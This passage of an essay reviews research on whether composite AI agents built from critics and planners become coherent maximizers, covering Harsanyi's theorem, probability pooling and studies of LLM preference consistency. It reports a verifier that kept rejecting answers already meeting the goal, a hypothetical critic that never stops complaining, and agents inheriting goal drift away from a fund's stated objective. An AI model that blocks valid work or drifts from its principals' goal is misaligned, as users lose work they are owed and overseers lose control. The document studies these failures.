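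The contract argument ranks definite outcomes, while a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 covers gambles. It assumes that every member maximizes expected utility, that the whole does too, and that they agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that the whole respects unanimity. In the version that Mongin (1994) states, this means that the whole is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The utility function of the whole must then be

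U = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions and the other letters are constants. This version allows zero or negative weights. A stronger unanimity condition makes the weights positive: the whole must also prefer a gamble that is better for one member and no worse for the others.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result from a choice about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Let U be 0 if both get coconuts, and compare two coin tosses:

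- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Either way, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the whole must be as well. Since it maximizes expected utility,

½·U(apple, strawberry) = ½·U(apple, coconut) + ½·U(coconut, strawberry)

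The utility of the whole is therefore the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. When only Ann's fruit varies, unanimity makes the whole rank every gamble as Ann does, so her part must be a constant multiple of her own utility. The same applies to Bob.

A weighted sum escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses more than rankings. With equal weights, the pizza committee gives pepperoni a score of 5 and anchovy a score of 4. Suppose John's utilities for mushroom and anchovy were 2.7 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 1. He would rank the pizzas in the same order, but anchovy would score 5.5 and beat pepperoni. Arrow's independence condition forbids such a reversal.

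Gambles can measure how strongly John prefers one pizza to another. For example, if his utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni, he is indifferent between mushroom and a coin toss between the other two. But gambles can't show whether one unit for John matters as much as one for David. The weights determine that. Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem assumes that such comparisons make sense or supplies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that it does neither, because the theorem sums only the values that the group as a whole assigns to each member's outcome.

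The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Treutlein points out that even "equal weights" means nothing until someone puts the utilities on a common scale, for instance by giving them the same range or the same variance. Both methods lead to equal weights for John and David, because John's utilities and David's are both the numbers from 0 to 4, each used once. In the contract example, equal weights produce the highest combined total, 390, but David would get 190 and would refuse to sign.

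The lottery that both members accept corresponds to different weights. If David's utility counts twice as much as John's, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7, and mushroom scores only 4. The committee should then always swap mushroom for anchovy, and the lottery only breaks the tie between anchovy and pepperoni. Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that any efficient outcome can be described this way if the weights are worked out afterwards. The weights may therefore describe the result of the bargaining without determining it.

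Amartya Sen's best-known criticism of the theorem is that utilities derived from choices between gambles need not measure well-being, so adding them up need not maximize total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report his view that the theorem has little relevance to social ethics. The criticism matters less here than in ethics because the scores of the shop's critics don't have to measure well-being, but someone still has to decide how many points of safety a point of speed is worth.

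A greater limitation for the merging argument is that Harsanyi assumes the group as a whole maximizes expected utility. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the weighted sum without this assumption. In its model, an agent acts for several people and chooses its whole policy in advance, possibly by lottery. If the people share beliefs and no other policy would benefit one of them without harming another, the policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. This supports the contract argument, but only for members who can bind themselves to a complete policy.

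### When the members make different predictions

Members with different beliefs generally should not agree to fixed weights. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an efficient policy must give more weight over time to the members whose predictions come true. Members who insist on fixed weights can miss out on gains.

Suppose a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse, and neither cares about the colour. Sharing the cake equally gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

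No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has weight 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and shares the cake if r is in between. None of these choices depends on the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but either Alice or Bob would still expect less than 27.

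An efficient policy makes the weights depend on the evidence. After a series of observations o, it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁ + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two members originally gave to those observations, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that each now expects from the action. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's.

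Small differences in accuracy greatly change how much influence each member has after many observations. Suppose Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 60%, and Bob gives each 40%. If all ten occur, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. In the shop, a safety critic that predicted events slightly worse than the speed critic could lose almost all its influence. A designer may have good reason to reject that result, since safety would matter as much as before.

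When Alice and Bob have different beliefs, an efficient committee of the two doesn't maximize any fixed utility function over outcomes, because how much it values Alice's cake depends on whose predictions came true. Critch shows that the committee's policy is still optimal for an imaginary agent that is unsure whether it lives in a world that follows Alice's beliefs, where only Alice's utility counts, or in one that follows Bob's, where only Bob's does. The committee is still a maximizer in this looser sense, but Critch describes this link between facts and values as a fiction.

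The result also requires the members to know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks that Bob has useful information, she should want to learn it before betting. Both need a reason to report their beliefs honestly, and both must keep the agreement after one of them has lost. An efficient policy is not necessarily acceptable, because a policy that serves only Alice can be efficient.

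### When pooling benefits every member

Components can also merge by pooling their probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) represents each component as a probability distribution over outcomes. A component's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because language models train on the same kind of score. A component benefits from joining a pool if its expected utility is higher under the pool's distribution than under its own.

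A *linear pool* takes a weighted average of the components' probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* raises each component's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table compares them for two equally weighted components.

| Outcome | First component | Second component | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
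| Plan B | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| Plan C | 79% | 79% | 79% | 89.8% |
| Expected utility of each component | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.84 | −0.53 |

Both components gain from the logarithmic pool because it reduces the probability of any plan that either of them gives a very low probability. Plan C, their shared favourite, becomes more likely than it would be under either component alone.

Lee and colleagues prove that such examples exist for any number of components, as long as there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, two components that disagree can't both benefit. The pool's probability for the first outcome lies between theirs. The component with the lower probability gains from the increase only if that probability is above one half, and the other gains from the decrease only if its higher probability is below one half, so the two conditions can't both hold.

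A linear pool can never benefit some components without harming others. The pool is at least as spread out as its components are on average, so the weighted sum of their gains cannot be positive. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing a dictator at random.

Even logarithmic pooling can fail, because for some groups of components, no set of positive weights benefits every member. For example, suppose each of the shop's three critics assigns 60% probability to its favourite plan, 30% to its second choice and 10% to its last. With equal weights, the pool gives each plan a probability of one third, and every critic's expected utility falls from −0.90 to −1.34.

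This doesn't contradict the contract argument, because the two make different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compare how a component does in the pool with how it would do if it had full control. Wentworth and Lorell compare the pool with a committee where every component has a veto. A critic already in such a committee may therefore benefit from giving up its veto, even if it would have done better with full control than by joining.

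Lee and colleagues prove that a component can gain from joining a pool even when one of its own parts loses. This matters for agents with several levels, such as a planner that supervises subplanners. An agreement between two teams may give some members of each a reason to undermine it.

### Who would make the contract?

In a built agent, the easiest substitute for the contract is a change made by the designer. The shop's designer could replace the vetoes with a weighted sum of the critics' scores, which wouldn't require the critics to agree. With the earlier scores and equal weights, A+ gets 24 points, A gets 21 and B gets 12. A planner that compared whole sequences would therefore go through B to reach A+.

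But the designer's goals are not the same as the critics' scoring criteria. A veto against showing wrong prices may block changes that score well overall, and the designer may want it to. The contract argument shows that all the critics' scores could rise, but this matters to the shop's owner only if the scores measure what the owner wants. A designer can also keep the gaps deliberately, as Thornley proposes for agents that people need to be able to shut down.

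Training could have a similar effect if it rewarded the agent's final result and adjusted the components together. Critics that often blocked valuable plans would then receive less reward and might learn to let them through. However, if a critic always vetoes the move from A to B, the agent never discovers that it could then move to A+, so training can't reward the full sequence. If the components are fixed models with different prompts, training has no such effect unless someone optimizes the prompts or the rules that combine their outputs.

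The components could make the contract themselves only if they could recognize a repeated conflict, predict future offers, negotiate and keep their promises. Some language models may be able to do the first three, but many designs make promises hard to keep. Rethlas's verifier starts afresh each round, so it would not remember an agreement. Cursor's early agents often failed to follow even the rules for using a lock. To make a promise binding, ordinary code would have to store it and override any veto that would break it.

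## Whether measured systems become more coherent

A composite agent might become more unified even if its components can't make a binding contract. Better models might have more consistent preferences to begin with, or developers might train the components together. Evidence on either is hard to compare because researchers use "coherence" for three different properties.

A system has *consistent preferences* if its choices among many options fit one ranking. It has *repeatability* if it does the same thing each time it gets the same task. It has *goal persistence* if it works towards the same goal throughout a long task. Each of these imaginary online shop agents has only one of the three.

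| Agent | Consistent preferences | Repeatability | Goal persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority panel that receives proposals in a fixed order | No | Yes | No |
| Agent that obeys one critic, drawn at random each morning | Yes, within a day | No | No |
| Agent that always wants a faster page but picks plans by coin toss | No | No | Yes |

The panel moves from plan A to C to B and back to A in every run.

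Agents do not reliably repeat their actions when given the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs contained an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Some of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but with different inputs, and that the differences in inputs had no clear relation to success.

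### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of written outcomes and had them choose between the two by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times, so they could record how often the model chose each outcome.

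They then fitted a utility function with random noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the noise gives 84%.

Larger models fitted this description better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes contained cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. As models grew, their fitted utilities also better predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the fitting. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as a utility maximizer must. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the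 option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### Objections to forced choices

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a tie or a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such answers that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the nationality comparison using a rating scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o consistently rated the lives equally. Without the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred, and they gave one of these answers 48.2% to 100% of the time.

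Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that forced answers can conceal indifference in a predictable way. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Counting "always A" as an even split made the utility functions fit much better.

However, this doesn't show that the model was indifferent between the car and $3,000, because an agent with a gap in its preferences could also take the money once the offer had risen by $7,000. The small-improvement test would instead offer $3,100, which an indifferent agent would certainly prefer to the car but an agent with a gap might not. Without such a test, the greater decisiveness of larger models is weak evidence that their preferences are complete.

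In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting choices about new options. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these sequences and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model has consistent preferences, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement. The table shows how often whole sequences passed this test.

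| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped all four models, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one. Across all 16 configurations that Ajavi and colleagues tested, 59.5% of sequences passed on average. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because one small dip fails a whole sequence. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of sequences would pass. A model can also score well by ignoring the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the seven versions about equally often, which may account for part of its high score.

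The low cycle rate in *Utility Engineering* is compatible with these failures, because most of its 500 outcomes differ greatly, while the seven versions differ only slightly. Model judges likewise produce more cycles when the options are nearly equal. Whether scale helps is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a very wide range of ability, but the GPT-5.4 comparison covers only three related models, and the smaller two may have learned from the largest.

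The inconsistencies may also be structured. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas and two kinds of factual comparison. Suppose a model has one ranking and equal random noise on every option. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

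The shop agent that obeys a different critic each morning shows how this could happen. Its answers are consistent on any one day, but over many days it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A single model may therefore behave like a voting panel even without a second component. Chawla and colleagues claim only that this describes the model's choices, not what happens inside it. Their test also does not rule out the utility functions in *Utility Engineering*, which can break the 80% rule because some outcomes are noisier than others.

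### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied repeatability, and only in models' mistakes. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the shop should keep search results for exactly 75 seconds.

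| Agent's setting | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 55 or 95, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 70 or 80, equally often | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The last agent is by far the best of the three, so higher error-incoherence doesn't mean worse performance.

Hägele and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains some of this. But when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Length itself may not be the cause, since a run that has gone wrong could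 both take longer and produce a less predictable answer.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, because bias shrank faster than variance. Bias also shrank faster than variance as model size increased when Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a function step by step. They conclude that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

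Ensembling reduced the variance. Averaging E independent answers from o4-mini divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence becomes

(variance / E) / (bias² + variance / E)

If variance causes half the error of a single answer, it causes 20% of the error when four answers are averaged and 3% when 32 are. The ensemble is more repeatable than its members, but averaging does not remove mistakes they share, as Kohli's panel of nine judges showed. An agent can also average only actions it has not yet taken, such as drafts of an email before it sends one.

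### Why the two results can both be true

Mazeika and colleagues find a model's preferences by averaging over repeated answers, which removes the variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. A model could prefer working code to broken code in every comparison and still break a difficult program in a different way each time. The tasks also differ, since a model can name the better of two outcomes with one letter but may need dozens of actions to repair a program, and each action can go wrong.

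The results on reasoning are also compatible. Ajavi and colleagues found that most models they tested both with and without reasoning were more consistent when they could reason. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in most models, but that error-incoherence rose substantially when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same question.

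Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had known right answers, and they acknowledge that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing. Neither experiment directly measured goal persistence.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured goal drift in a simulation where an agent had to maximize a fund's profits while messages urged it to cut emissions. The newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps with hardly any lapses, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When other models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, several adopted the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The takeovers all continued one recorded run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But composite agents constantly pass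 work between components, and the experiment shows how a component that would keep a goal on its own can lose it when it takes over another's work.

### Tests of whole composite agents

Few experiments have tested the preferences of a group as a whole. In *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), groups of six small models discussed moral statements for four rounds and rated how much they agreed with each statement from 1 to 7. Reversing both the statement and the scale often shifted the group's result substantially, as it did for single models, although a consistent view would have stayed the same. The groups' ratings were also hard to predict from the members' separate ratings and were sometimes more extreme. A supervisor that tried to bring the members to agreement did not reliably move them towards its own view.

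A group of identical components can have different preferences from a single one. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two or three copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas. For all six models tested, the groups were more willing than the model alone to accept directly harming one person to help others. This shows that discussion changes preferences, but not whether it makes them more or less consistent.

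The benchmark in *Rationality Check!* (2025) scores "collective rationality" by accuracy and game payoffs rather than coherence. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for multi-agent systems, but its main figures are projections from a simulation. No published test seems to look for cycles in the final decisions of a planner with critics, or to fit a utility function to those decisions.

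Such a test could apply the method of *Utility Engineering*, with neutral answers allowed, to the whole agent's final decisions and to each component alone. Evidence about single models isn't enough, because consistent components can still form an inconsistent panel.

### Training the components together

Joint training could unify an agent without a contract, because the designer supplies one reward for all the components. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, trained a planner, which they call the actor, and a critic in this way. The pair works on mathematics problems, and the only reward is for correct answers, so a comment is worth

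the probability that the actor's revised answer is correct

At each step, Yuan and Xie sampled several possible answers or comments, estimated the value of each, and trained the models to favour the better ones. This training does not reward the critic for finding fault with a correct answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues trained only the critic.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the system based on a Ministral model got 58.2% right with its first answers and 63.2% with a vote over five successive answers. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 58.4% with Llama 3.1 and from 60.4% to 62.0% with Qwen2.5. Some of each gain may come from the vote. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the pair's preferences became more consistent.

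The actor and critic shared a purpose but remained separate models with different jobs. Specialization helped in this case, because when Yuan and Xie trained a single model to do both jobs, it struggled with the harder problems. However, a shared reward doesn't guarantee that both models learn the same goal, since different goals can earn the same reward during training and lead to different behaviour afterwards.

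Training every component on an unmodified shared reward is uncommon. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), most methods either train only the planner and leave the workers as they are, or estimate how much each agent contributed. One reason is that a shared reward can punish one component for another's failure, as *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) points out for a searcher and a writer. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) compromises by giving each component i the reward

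rᵢ = α·r_team + r_local,i

where α sets the weight of the team's result. The local term makes it clearer what each component did well, but it can also pull the components apart. If a tester's local reward were for finding faults and α were small, training could produce a critic that never stops complaining.

Most of the composite agents described so far combine separately trained models, or copies of one model with different prompts. Disagreeing doesn't change these models' weights, so they can block each other in the same way on every task. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that kept rejecting answers that already met the goal, because it prioritized its own job of admitting only certain answers. They left the components unchanged and trained a separate agent to watch the run and intervene. In a system with five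 roles, this supervisor raised performance by 5.34 points, whereas an untrained supervisor lowered it.

Separately trained components may still grow more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger, perhaps because they learn from overlapping data. *Contagion Networks* (2026) suggests that agents may also pick up the preferences of the models that evaluate them. Either effect could reduce accidental disagreements, but a critic prompted to judge only by speed would still disagree with one that judges only by safety.
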